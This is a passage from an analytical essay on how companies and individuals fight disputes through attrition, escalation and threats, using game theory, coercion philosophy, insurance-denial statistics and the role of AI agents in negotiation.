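| 2024 | HealthCare.gov plans | Medicare Advantage |
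| --- | --- | --- |
| Denials | about 85 million claims | 4.1 million requests |
| Share that patients or doctors appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that changed the decision | about 34% | 80.7% |

Out of every hundred Medicare Advantage denials, about nine changed after an appeal and 88 stood because nobody appealed. The 88 can't all have been mistakes. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some appeals succeeded only because they supplied a missing document. Still, 3.6 million denials went unchallenged, so many of them could have been wrong even if the error rate was far below 80%.

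The HealthCare.gov figure of 0.3% exaggerates how easily patients give up, because it includes duplicate claims and paperwork errors, many of which may never have cost a patient anything. Surveys instead ask about denials that people remember. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, one in five privately insured adults said that they or a family member had been refused care that a doctor recommended. Only about half of those who experienced a denial appealed, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026). The others were unsure whether they had a right to appeal or whether it would matter.

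Some people fail to appeal because they don't know they can, rather than because the other side outlasted them. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they could appeal a health insurance denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Better information would help people who don't know about this right more than a larger budget would.

For others, delay is clearly the problem. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41% of those refused advance approval said the refusal had delayed their care, and 28% said a health problem had got worse. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026), a health advocate's newsletter, describes patients whose providers threatened to send their overdue bills to collections while they waited for the insurer to respond to their appeals.

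It is less certain whether automation has made this worse. A class action alleges that UnitedHealthcare used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the insurer's parent company to hand over documents about the algorithm, nH Predict. The plaintiffs say that appeals reversed more than 90% of the claim denials (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*).

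That number is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems, because more than 80% of appeals succeeded across Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers, but it required approval less often than most, and its denials per member were close to the average. The documents may show whether the software caused denials that a human reviewer would not have made. Medicare began testing AI for advance approvals in six states in January 2026, and public information about that technology is also limited.

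### Where outlasting fails

Attrition works only if the dispute can last longer than the weaker side can. Suppose an arbitrator will decide the deposit case in week eight and will probably award the tenant $800. Waiting costs her $320, which she can afford, and leaves her with $480. The company can no longer outlast her, and it expects to pay $808 if it fights, including the cost of its agent, so it should settle for between $480 and $808. If the arbitrator takes twelve weeks, she runs out of money first, so she again gives up immediately. (These figures leave out discounting.) A short deadline can therefore help her more than a generous award that comes late. According to KFF's Medicare Advantage analysis, a federal rule that took effect in April 2024 shortens the standard time for advance approval decisions by Medicare Advantage plans and certain other insurers.

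Independent review helps only people who appeal that far. In a study of four states, external reviewers overturned almost half of the health insurance denials they considered, though only 30% of those for cancer genetic tests, according to KFF. Yet HealthCare.gov customers filed only about 5,900 external appeals in 2024, or one for every 14,500 denied claims.

A default ruling spares people from having to pursue a company that ignores them. If a tenant wins when the company fails to answer by a fixed date, the company can't wear the tenant down by staying silent. The protection is weaker against an AI agent, because software rarely misses a deadline. Default rulings can also hurt individuals. Courts usually rule for whoever brought the case if the other side doesn't respond, and debt collectors win many lawsuits because the debtor never answers. Limits on how often a collector may contact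 a debtor restrict persistence outside court.

Individuals can also pool their claims. If a lawsuit costs $4,000 a week, no tenant could pay for it alone, but a thousand tenants could share it at $4 each. With $400 apiece, they could last 100 weeks. Hardly any patient could have kept the UnitedHealthcare case going alone. It may involve thousands of people in 21 states, and the parties were still exchanging documents more than two years after it began. But pooling also raises the stakes for the company, from $1,200 to $1.2 million.

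AI tools now make it easier for people with a single claim to persist. Semuels (2026) recommends them in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* for fighting back against insurers that use AI. In an example from Unell, an insurer insists on an X-ray before an MRI, and a California regulator has already overturned a similar denial. The tool could reuse the regulator's wording in the new appeal, which would save the patient hours of work and supply an argument that has succeeded before.

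Cheap help wouldn't win the tenant a pure contest of endurance. If it cut her cost to $2 a week, she would still give up immediately nine times out of ten in Levin's version with 1% doubts, because the company's cost would still be lower. But it would let her hold out for the arbitrator's decision, since waiting twelve weeks would cost her $24 instead of $480.

When both sides can persist cheaply, disputes may simply last longer. In the basic model, if both sides pay $1 a week, the average contest over the deposit would take 600 weeks, more than eleven years, and would still cost them $1,200 in total. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys already find cases harder to resolve because AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and leads them to second-guess their lawyers.

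Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, describes clients who tell an Ohio firm what outcome to expect based on an AI tool's answer, even when it contradicts legal advice. An employment lawyer in Ontario has had to talk clients out of claims that had no legal basis. Both firms now cover AI use in their agreements with new clients.

These are lawyers' impressions, and lawyers benefit somewhat when clients don't question them. Some clients who hold out may also be right to refuse a poor settlement. But the problem is real when a chatbot's advice is wrong. A tenant whose chatbot assures her that a court will award the full $1,200 would turn down a $700 settlement, even if her claim was worth no more than that.

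## Escalation: winning by raising the cost of the contest

In escalation, a party chooses to make the contest more expensive, whereas in a war of attrition costs build up by themselves and each side decides only when to stop. The company hires a lawyer, or the tenant pays a surveyor to inspect the floors, and the other side has to match the spending or risk losing. An AI agent makes waiting almost free, but its principal still has to pay for court fees and expert witnesses. The principal's own money therefore matters more in escalation than the low cost of its software.

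### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik described the best-known model of escalation in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also pays their bid and gets nothing. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) recounts that Shubik recommended playing "during a party when spirits are high". Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if B stops. B then faces the same choice, so the bids can climb far past a dollar even though each one looks sensible when it is made.

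Fifteen years later, *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) gave the first solution for how rational bidders should play. It assumes that both players have the same known budget and bid in nickels. If each has $2.50, the first bidder should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid.

The argument works backward from $2.50, which nobody can top. A player who has already bid $1.55 would add 95 cents to reach $2.50 and win a dollar. A rival with a lower bid wouldn't, because it would have to add at least a dollar. The first player to bid $1.55 therefore effectively wins. By the same reasoning, so does the first to bid 60 cents, which is 95 cents lower. The opener therefore gets the dollar for 60 cents, without any escalation.

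This solution is hard to use in practice. If each player had $2.85, the right opening bid would be 95 cents, but with $2.90 it would be 5 cents, so players who misjudged the budgets by a nickel could open far too low.

Later work showed that some escalation is compatible with rational play. *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations* (Leininger, 1989) analyzed a more general version of the auction and found equilibria in which both sides bid each other up and then stop at the same level, in a draw. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) returned to the original rules and showed that bidding can escalate but that, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, rational players never pay more than a dollar in total on average.

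### When one side can spend more

A company and an individual in a dispute rarely have equal budgets. Leininger studied unequal budgets in *Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, where an established firm and a newcomer spend money to win a patent. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky reached very similar results in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (2006) and credited him with them. The outcome depends on whether a player can make a *jump bid*, a large increase in spending made all at once.

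If the players can only add a little at a time, the one with the larger budget wins, however little it values the prize. This is why the tenant's ten weeks were worthless. If they can add a lot at once, each has a ceiling, which is the smaller of its budget and the value it puts on winning, and the one with the higher ceiling usually wins. The tenant's ceiling is $400 and the company's is just under $1,200, so the company wins. It spends at most a dollar, because the tenant knows it could spend much more.

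Jumping can also let a poorer party win if it cares more about the outcome. Suppose the company expects bad publicity from keeping the deposit and so values winning at only $300. If the tenant acts first and spends $300 at once on legal help, the company gives up, because it would have to spend as much as winning is worth to it. If they had raised their spending in small steps, the company would still have beaten her.

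But if the company acts first, it can stop her by spending a little over $100. She could respond by spending her whole $400, but the company would then need less than another $300 to pass her. Winning would still be worth that to the company, so she should quit. This is the exception that Dekel and colleagues found to the rule about ceilings, and it shows how a bidder who spends early can beat a poorer opponent who wants the prize much more.

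An opening bid can also convey information. Dekel and colleagues describe a version of the contest in which neither side knows how much the other values the prize. In one equilibrium, the size of the opening bid reveals the bidder's value, and an opponent with a lower value drops out.

Many disputes consist of several separate fights, over documents, witnesses and then the hearing. In *Budget-Constrained Multi-Battle Contests*, Cheng, Chen and Hon (2018) asked how much money would guarantee winning most of a series of battles when neither side recovers what it spends. They assumed that the opponent sees every bid before responding. Twice the opponent's budget is enough for any number of battles, or four times if the opponent can also make some of them worthless. Against the tenant's $400, a company would need at most $1,600 for that guarantee, and having millions more would not strengthen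 it.

### Spending without seeing the other side's budget at work

Often neither side can see how much the other is spending. Suppose the tenant and the company prepare their cases for the same deadline, and whoever spends more wins the $1,200. This is an *all-pay contest*, in which everyone pays what they spent, win or lose. The tenant can spend up to $400, and both sides know it.

The company can be sure to win by spending $401, which leaves it about $800, so it will never accept a plan that gives it less on average. But if it spent that much every time, the tenant would stay out. The company could then win with a dollar, which would tempt her back in, so both sides have to be unpredictable.

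Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the tenant spends *x* or less. A company that spends *x* expects 1,200 × *F*(*x*) − *x*. For it to be willing to vary its spending, this has to equal $800 at every level up to $400, which gives

*F*(*x*) = (800 + *x*) / 1,200

At *x* = 0 this is 2/3, so the tenant spends nothing two-thirds of the time. Otherwise she picks an amount between zero and $400, with every amount equally likely.

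In equilibrium, her expected gain from spending is zero, the same as from staying out. If *G*(*x*) is the chance that the company spends less than *x*, then 1,200 × *G*(*x*) − *x* = 0, so *G*(*x*) = *x* / 1,200. At $400 this is 1/3, so the company spends the full $400 the other two-thirds of the time.

| | Tenant | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of spending nothing | 67% | 0% |
| Average spending | $67 | $333 |
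| Chance of winning | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Average gain after costs | $0 | $800 |

In general, if the prize is *V* and the weaker side's budget is *B*, the stronger side's expected gain is *V* − *B* and the weaker side's is zero. In Betto and Thomas (2023), *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, a player's expected gain equals the prize multiplied by the chance that its rival spends nothing. Here, that formula also gives $1,200 × 2/3 = $800.

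If a relative lent the tenant another $400, the company's expected gain would fall to $400, but the tenant's would still be zero. All the extra money would go to lawyers and surveyors.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the bigger spender always wins. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each side would then spend $300 and expect to gain $300. The tenant can afford $300, so the company's larger budget would give it no advantage. Real courts fall between these two models, and they also consider who is right. Money matters most where an extra expert or a better brief can easily sway a judge.

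### Lawsuits and bidding wars

Many claims are worth less than they cost to pursue, but a threat to sue over one can still be credible. Suppose a court would award the tenant $800 and each side would pay $1,000 in legal costs, half for preparation and half for the hearing. After the preparation, she would pay only another $500 to collect $800. The company would then face $1,300 in damages and remaining costs, so the two might settle for around $800. Knowing this, she has reason to pay for the preparation, and the company has reason to settle before she pays for it. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk made this argument in 1996.

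This approach fails if most of the cost comes early. If preparation cost her $900 and the hearing $100, she would spend $900 to get a settlement of about $800. A company can raise her early costs by demanding many documents in the first week, and an AI agent can draft such demands almost for free. The tenant in our example, who has $400, couldn't pay for even the cheaper preparation.

Companies can also justify spending more on a case than the amount in dispute. In his 1974 essay on why the "haves" come out ahead, the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that repeat players litigate to shape the rules as well as to win the money at stake. They can settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. A property company with a thousand similar disputes could spend $10,000 on a favorable ruling, or $10 per dispute, while no single tenant would spend $10,000 to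 oppose it.

An ordinary bidding war is less dangerous for individuals. A well-funded automated buyer may outbid a family for a house or a concert ticket, but the family loses only what it spent preparing its bid, such as an inspection fee. The contest becomes all-pay when buyers have to invest in speed. High-frequency trading firms spend millions of dollars on faster connections and can't recover the money when a rival gets to a trade first. *Buying Time* (Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and presents a system that lets traders on a blockchain pay for a limited head start. In the paper's model, traders spend exactly as much as they would in a pure race for speed, but most of the money goes to the platform, which can use it to reduce users' fees. Someone trading from a phone would still rarely win such a race.

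### People spend too much when they can choose how much

*The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, by Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, notes that people in experiments pay considerably more than a dollar for the dollar, and explores whether spite could be the reason. If two players each have $2.50 and care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit, one should end up bidding $2.50 and the other $1.50. Against someone interested only in money, a player that spiteful wins the dollar for a nickel, because the other should never bid. Spite wouldn't rescue the tenant, though, since the company can spend more than $400.

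*Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2007) found that volunteers spent more than theory predicts in all-pay auctions but less than predicted in wars of attrition, where each side waits for the other to quit. If disputes work the same way, a company would do better to drag out the tenant's case than to start a spending contest. She might quit a slow dispute too early, but once she started hiring experts, she might spend more than was good for either side.

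One possible reason is the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something because of money already spent on it. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) tested this in a two-stage contest. Players who had spent more in the first stage dropped out less often and bid more in the second, especially if they were behind, although in theory their earlier spending should have mattered only through the lead or deficit it created. But a large lead discouraged further bidding by both sides, so the tenant might feel pressure both to continue and to stop.

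Unequal strength can also make conflict more likely. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) reports a bargaining experiment in which conflict was more common between unequal players when they chose their own demands. When an outside mediator proposed the split, inequality made no difference to how often conflict occurred. A neutral proposal might therefore stop the tenant and the company from escalating even if the strength of each stays the same.

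### Language models usually cut their losses

Few studies have examined language models in these contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) found no published comparison of models and people in all-pay auctions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including an all-pay auction. Their competitiveness scores were between 0.28 and 0.38, with no consistent difference between developers, but they differed greatly in how often they cooperated. Switching to another developer's model may therefore have more effect on how readily an agent cooperates than on how it escalates.

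In ordinary second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people bid too much, while most of the language models that departed from theory bid too little, according to *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

More experiments test whether models keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already spent. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no such sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, even when the prompt named the effect. In people, earlier spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested the model Jev, which refused further investment in all 2,000 responses, although mentioning past spending raised the probability it gave to investing by 5 to 9 percentage points. Older models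 may have been more prone to this effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

Whether a model keeps investing in a failing choice can depend on the setting. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini, now well out of date, invest a company's money in two stages. The model gave its chosen division only $4.65 million of the next $20 million after bad results, compared with $14.41 million after good ones. Yet when two copies of the model decided together as equals, they kept backing the failing choice in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy was in charge and the other advised.

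In another experiment, the researchers told the model that it was an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades. The model gave that division 69% of a new $50 million investment. This result is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost fallacy, because the executive's stock options also depended on the division.

A company's agent may therefore be less likely than the tenant to escalate out of stubbornness, unless the company has it work with other agents or instructs it to defend a position no matter what. This may not help the tenant much, since a calculating opponent would still outspend her whenever that is profitable.

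### Where raising the stakes fails

Some legal rules make the loser pay the winner's costs. Suppose the tenant has an 80% chance of winning $1,200 and each side would spend $1,000. If each side pays its own costs, she loses $40 on average by suing. If the loser pays for both, she gains $560 on average. But she has a 20% chance of owing $2,000, four times her $500 in savings, so she may still not dare to sue.

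One-way cost shifting removes part of that risk. Under the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, for example, a debt collector who loses must pay the debtor's reasonable attorney's fees, but a debtor who loses normally doesn't pay the collector's. Under a rule like that, the tenant could lose at most her own $1,000.

Two-way fee shifting can also encourage spending. A company that is 80% sure of winning expects to pay only 20 cents of each extra dollar it spends, because the other side pays the full dollar if the company wins. Betto and Thomas show that when spending changes the value of winning, lowering the weaker side's costs can leave that side worse off.

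Small-claims courts limit the advantage of a larger legal budget. In California, lawyers generally can't represent either side at the hearing. However, a defendant who loses can appeal and bring a lawyer to a new hearing, while the person who brought the claim can't appeal. A tenant who wins against a corporate landlord may therefore still have to pay for a lawyer or face the company's lawyer without one.

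A direct cap on spending can help the weaker side but make the contest more wasteful. If a rule limited the company to the tenant's $400 and a coin toss decided ties, both would spend the full amount and have an even chance of winning. Her expected gain would rise from nothing to $200. But total spending would double, from an average of $400 to $800, because neither side could deter the other by outspending it. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale found this effect in 1998 in a model of caps on political lobbying. A cap of $100 would work better here, since each side would expect to gain $500 and they would spend only $200 in total. The cap would also have to count the work of AI agents somehow, or a company could get around it by using them to draft legal documents for almost nothing.

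Mass arbitration puts pressure on a company by making it pay fees on many separate cases at once. Many companies require customers and workers to bring disputes one at a time to a private arbitrator, and often agree to pay most of the fees. This works well for a company if few people file claims, but law firms have learned to file thousands at once. In February 2020 a federal judge in California ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 couriers. The filing fees, at $1,900 per case, came to about $9.5 million before anyone had argued a claim. In 2021 Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement for customers after facing about 75,000 claims.

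The advantage depends on who has to pay the arbitration fees. Uber's contract required a Canadian driver to pay about US$14,500 to start arbitration, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the arbitration clause in *Uber v Heller* (2020). If the property company had to pay $1,900 for each of a thousand tenants, it would spend $1.9 million to defend $1.2 million in deposits. AI could make such filings cheaper to prepare, but many contracts now send mass claims to arbitration in small batches, which spreads out the fees and can leave the people in the last batch waiting for years.

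## Ultimatums, threats and offers that intimidate

A company that doesn't want to wait or spend money can try to end a dispute with one message. It can make a tenant a low offer and call it final, or give her until midnight to accept. It can add a threat, such as billing her for the floors. Or it can offer so much money that refusing feels impossible, as when a landlord offers someone with a cheap lease $50,000 to move out.

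All of these can frighten or overwhelm a person, but only the bill for the floors is obviously a threat. Philosophers disagree about whether the others can coerce anyone, mainly because they disagree about what to compare the consequences of refusing with.

### What happens if she refuses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies the conditions that the philosopher Robert Nozick listed in 1969 for one party to coerce another. Under these conditions, the company coerces the tenant out of suing if it wants to stop her and tells her that a lawsuit would bring a consequence that makes suing worse for her than not suing. She also has to believe this and decide against suing partly to avoid that consequence. If she sues anyway, the company has only attempted coercion.

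A shop also attaches a consequence to not paying, so Nozick had to distinguish threats from offers. He counted a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than their *baseline*, the situation they would have been in without the proposal. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, which doesn't happen on a normal walk home, so the robber is making a threat.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and one day proposes to spare him if he does an unpleasant task. The proposal is an offer compared with a usual day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

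In *Coercion* (1987), which still sets the standard in this debate, Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal coerces someone if she has no reasonable choice but to accept it and refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be, typically because the other side would violate her rights. He drew on American court decisions, including ones about contracts signed under duress. His test explains why a boss who threatens to fire an employee for not working doesn't coerce him, even though the employee would prefer to be paid for nothing.

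Suppose the company tells the tenant that $400 is its final proposal. If it usually keeps the whole deposit, refusing leaves her no worse off than its other tenants, so the proposal is an offer. If the $1,200 is rightfully hers, the proposal is a threat to keep withholding her money. The company and the tenant disagree about whether the money is hers, so Wertheimer's test can't classify the proposal until someone settles that dispute.

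*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) raised a similar objection to moral baselines. People who call low wages coercive mean that the wages take away workers' freedom, and they give this as a reason the wages are wrong. If we have to know who is in the right before we can call anything coercive, calling low wages coercive adds nothing to the argument.

### Offers that coerce

Zimmerman kept the ordinary baseline but argued that some offers also coerce, depending on how the person came to need them. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. A second factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad one. Both exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

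Zimmerman gives another case similar to the tenant's, in which a man has owed a woman money for so long that she has given up hope of getting it back. He then offers to repay her if she does something unpleasant for him. She would rather do it than go without the money, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the debtor is the one keeping the money from her.

This doesn't completely avoid the question of who is in the right. In a footnote, Zimmerman says he isn't sure whether it is coercive for someone to take back his own stolen car and then offer it to the thief in return for a favor. If the tenant did ruin the carpet, the company is in much the same position as the car's owner.

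The company's intentions can matter too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with selling heroin and then offer to reduce the charge. One believes the case is strong and would have brought the charge anyway. The other has a weak case and brings the charge only to scare the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive. With an AI agent that can write a bill in seconds, a company could do the same by billing the tenant $800 for floors it would never have sued over, then offering to drop the bill if she accepts $400.

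| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen | Zimmerman's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final offer of $400 | Offer | Threat if the deposit is rightfully hers | Coercive if the company keeps her from money she would otherwise have |
| $400 until midnight | Offer | Threat if the deposit is rightfully hers | Coercive if the company keeps her from money she would otherwise have |
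| $400, or a bill for the floors | Threat if the company wouldn't normally bill her | Threat unless she damaged the floors | Threat if the company wouldn't normally bill her |
| $50,000 to move out | Offer | Offer | Coercive if the landlord first made the apartment unlivable |

The deadline can stop the tenant from finding out what her alternatives are, though it doesn't turn an offer into a threat. She might feel on Tuesday night that she has no choice, even if by Thursday she might learn that a court claim is worth $700.

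Philosophers have debated very large offers mostly in connection with paying people to take part in medical research. In *Payment for research participation*, Wertheimer and Miller (2008) argued that such payments never coerce anyone, although they may tempt people into bad decisions. Many people who work in research ethics disagree. In one survey of researchers, ethics committee members and others, 82% said a payment would be coercive if it made participants feel they had no reasonable alternative.

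Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, argue that the two sides of the debate over payment mean different things by coercion. Coercion that makes consent invalid requires a threat to violate someone's rights or neglect a duty to them, so an ordinary payment doesn't qualify. But a payment can still force a person to serve someone else's purposes if taking it is her only way to avoid something she finds unacceptable. Whether it does depends on her need rather than the size of the payment. By this account, $50,000 doesn't coerce a tenant with good savings, even if refusing it would be foolish, while $500 might coerce one who can't buy food.

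Reducing the payment wouldn't necessarily help the person offered it. In Millum and Garnett's main example, an ethics committee makes researchers drastically cut a $100 payment on the grounds that it would be "coercive" to people who live on less than a dollar a day. The cut would leave participants with less money for food and medicine.

Some philosophers judge whether a proposal is coercive by how much pressure it puts on a person. Joel Feinberg argues that an extremely tempting offer can coerce if it puts as much pressure on someone as a threat would. But his account also implies that a threat to pat someone on the back is coercive if that person dreads it enough.

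### How a bargainer makes a threat believable

Even a clear threat works only if the tenant believes it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can constrain an opponent by binding himself. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he won't pay it. If the seller can see this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

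The bet is a *commitment*, a step that prevents someone from backing down or penalizes them for it. Using an agent can also be a commitment. In one of Schelling's examples, directors authorize their agent to pay $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A company could instruct its AI agent never to offer more than $400, and no argument from the tenant would then change the agent's position.

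A company negotiating with a tenant can rewrite its AI agent's instructions in a minute, and the tenant can't see them. If the agent tells her "I am not authorized to offer more," that is weak evidence that the company won't. A midnight deadline is also weak evidence that the offers will stop. If the company would gain by settling for $400 at 11:59, it would still gain by settling at 12:01. Unless there is an outside reason for the deadline, such as a court filing date, she can reasonably expect another offer.

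The tenant can commit herself too. Schelling pointed out that someone who can't receive messages may have an advantage, because the other side can't talk them out of their position. She could state the lowest amount she will accept, authorize a friend to collect exactly that, and go hiking out of contact for a month. But if the company has already committed itself to paying less, they can't reach a deal. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models each side's commitment as a penalty for backing down and finds that bargainers who know each other well still agree immediately.

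### Choosing what happens if the talks fail

In his 1953 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, John Nash added a stage to his earlier bargaining model. Each side first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. The threats determine how badly off each side would be without an agreement, and the two then divide the gain from reaching one.

Suppose the company threatens to bill the tenant for the floors and pass the bill to a debt collector. This would cost her $400 in fees and damaged credit and cost the company $100. If both are equally patient and risk-neutral, her share of the deposit is

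(1,200 − 400 + 100) / 2 = $450

Without the threat she would get $600. In this version of the model, a threat improves the company's terms only if it would hurt her more than it would hurt the company. If she responds by threatening a complaint to the city that would cost the company $250 and her $50, the harm from carrying out both threats would total $450 to her and $350 to the company, and her share rises to $550.

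The threat is much more powerful against someone who can't absorb the loss. We can repeat the calculation with the logarithmic utility from the earlier example, in which the tenant has $500 in savings and gets $503 without any threat. If the talks fail and the company carries out its threat, she will have $100 left, and the company will be down $100. The settlement *x* then satisfies

(1,300 − *x*) / (500 + *x*) = ln((500 + *x*)/100)

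which gives about $133. The threat has cost her $370, compared with $150 if she were risk-neutral. Nobody has sent a bill or hired a debt collector.

However, Nash assumed that each side has to carry out its threat if the talks fail, though he recognized that it normally wouldn't want to. Suppose the company offers $400 and the tenant refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the company $100 and recover nothing, because she doesn't owe anything for the floors. If the company cares only about this dispute, it will drop the threat and split the deposit evenly, so the tenant should refuse the $400 if she is certain of that.

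She probably won't be certain whether the threat is real. Refusing gets her $600 if the company is bluffing and $200, after the $400 loss, if it isn't. She should accept the $400 offer if she thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be real.

Being able to absorb a loss doesn't by itself make a threat credible. The company can afford to waste $100, but that isn't a reason to do it. She can't carry out a threat that costs more than she has, however angry she is. The company's resources matter more if carrying out a threat today brings better terms in later disputes, since it has the money to wait for that benefit. AI agents also lower the cost of following through. If an agent could pursue the bill for $2 instead of $100, even a small later benefit would justify doing so.

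Some threats are credible without any of this. If the tenant had really damaged the floors and a court would probably award the company $500, the company would have good reason to sue her even if it didn't care about its reputation.

### Opponents who might never give in

*Reputational bargaining* shows how a small doubt about whether the other side will ever give in can decide a dispute. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), each side has a small chance of being immovable, always making the same demand and never accepting less. A flexible side can pretend to be immovable, and the outcome depends on which side stops pretending first. The model resembles Levin's war of attrition, except that the side that gives in still gets whatever the other side's demand leaves.

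Suppose the tenant and the company each demand 80% of the deposit, or $960, and each has a 5% chance of being immovable. The one who gives in gets $240, which is $720 less than the other gets. We leave out their weekly costs for now and count only the discount factors.

The tenant loses $2.40 by waiting a week, which is 1% of the $240 she could have had. To keep her indifferent between waiting and giving in, the company's weekly probability of giving in has to be 2.40/720, or 1/300. The company loses only 24 cents by waiting a week, so the tenant's weekly probability of giving in has to be 0.24/720, or 1/3,000.

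In general, if the two sides *i* and *j* demand shares *a<sub>i</sub>* and *a<sub>j</sub>*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which side *i* discounts the future, side *j* gives in at the rate

λ*<sub>j</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* (1 − *a<sub>j</sub>*) / (*a<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>j</sub>* − 1)

Each week without a concession makes both sides look more stubborn, because only flexible parties ever give in. At 1/300 a week, the company's probability of being immovable would rise from 5% to 100% in 300 × ln 20 weeks, or about 899 weeks. The tenant's would take about 8,987 weeks. But both have to reach 100% at the same time, for the same reason as in Levin's model.

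The tenant's probability of being immovable therefore has to start higher, at *e* to the power of −899/3,000, or 74%, to reach 100% in week 899. It can only jump from 5% to 74% if most flexible tenants give in at the very beginning. The share of all tenants who hold out has to be 0.05/0.741, or 6.7%, so the probability that the tenant gives in at once is about 93%.

We can check this with the formula in Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), *Reputational Bargaining*. If *z* is each side's initial probability of being immovable, the chance that the tenant gives in immediately is

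1 − *z*<sub>tenant</sub> × *z*<sub>company</sub><sup>−λ<sub>tenant</sub>/λ<sub>company</sub></sup> = 1 − 0.05 × 0.05<sup>−0.1</sup> = 1 − 0.05<sup>0.9</sup> = 0.933

The chance that the tenant gives in at the start can't exceed 95%, because the immovable 5% of tenants never give in. Adding weekly costs of $40 for the tenant and $1 for the company's agent raises it only slightly, to 94.5%. But if a clerk at $45 a week handled the dispute, the tenant would have no reason to give in at the start, and the company would give in at the start 17% of the time. The agent helps the company here by making it cheap to keep pretending that it will never give in.

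The agent's speed doesn't matter as long as both sides can make offers frequently. Abreu and Gul proved that the result is then the same for any order of offers.

Demanding too much can backfire. Suppose the tenant asks for half the deposit and the company demands 98%, which would leave her $24. Without the weekly costs of keeping the dispute open, she loses 24 cents a week by refusing the $24, while the company loses 60 cents a week by refusing the $600 it could have. The company now gives in immediately 83% of the time. Her weekly cost of $40 would wipe out this advantage, so the advantage mainly protects people who can leave a dispute open without spending time on it.

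A bargainer can also announce a demand that rises to compensate for each week of delay. Wolitzky showed in 2012 that someone with a 5% chance of being bound by such an announcement can secure about 25% of the money from an opponent who isn't committed. For the tenant, that would be $300.

People behave partly as the model predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer told volunteers that they might face another person or a computer that never changed its demand. The volunteers copied the computer's demands more often than when everyone knew they faced people, but many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. On eBay, only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement, according to data cited in *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026). Real tenants would therefore probably give in at once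 less than 93% of the time.

### One policy for thousands of disputes

An individual may refuse to concede out of anger or principle, but a company can have a more practical reason, which Schelling summarized as "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." He noted that an insurer's threat to sue is more convincing than a private citizen's because the insurer's reputation matters in later accidents.

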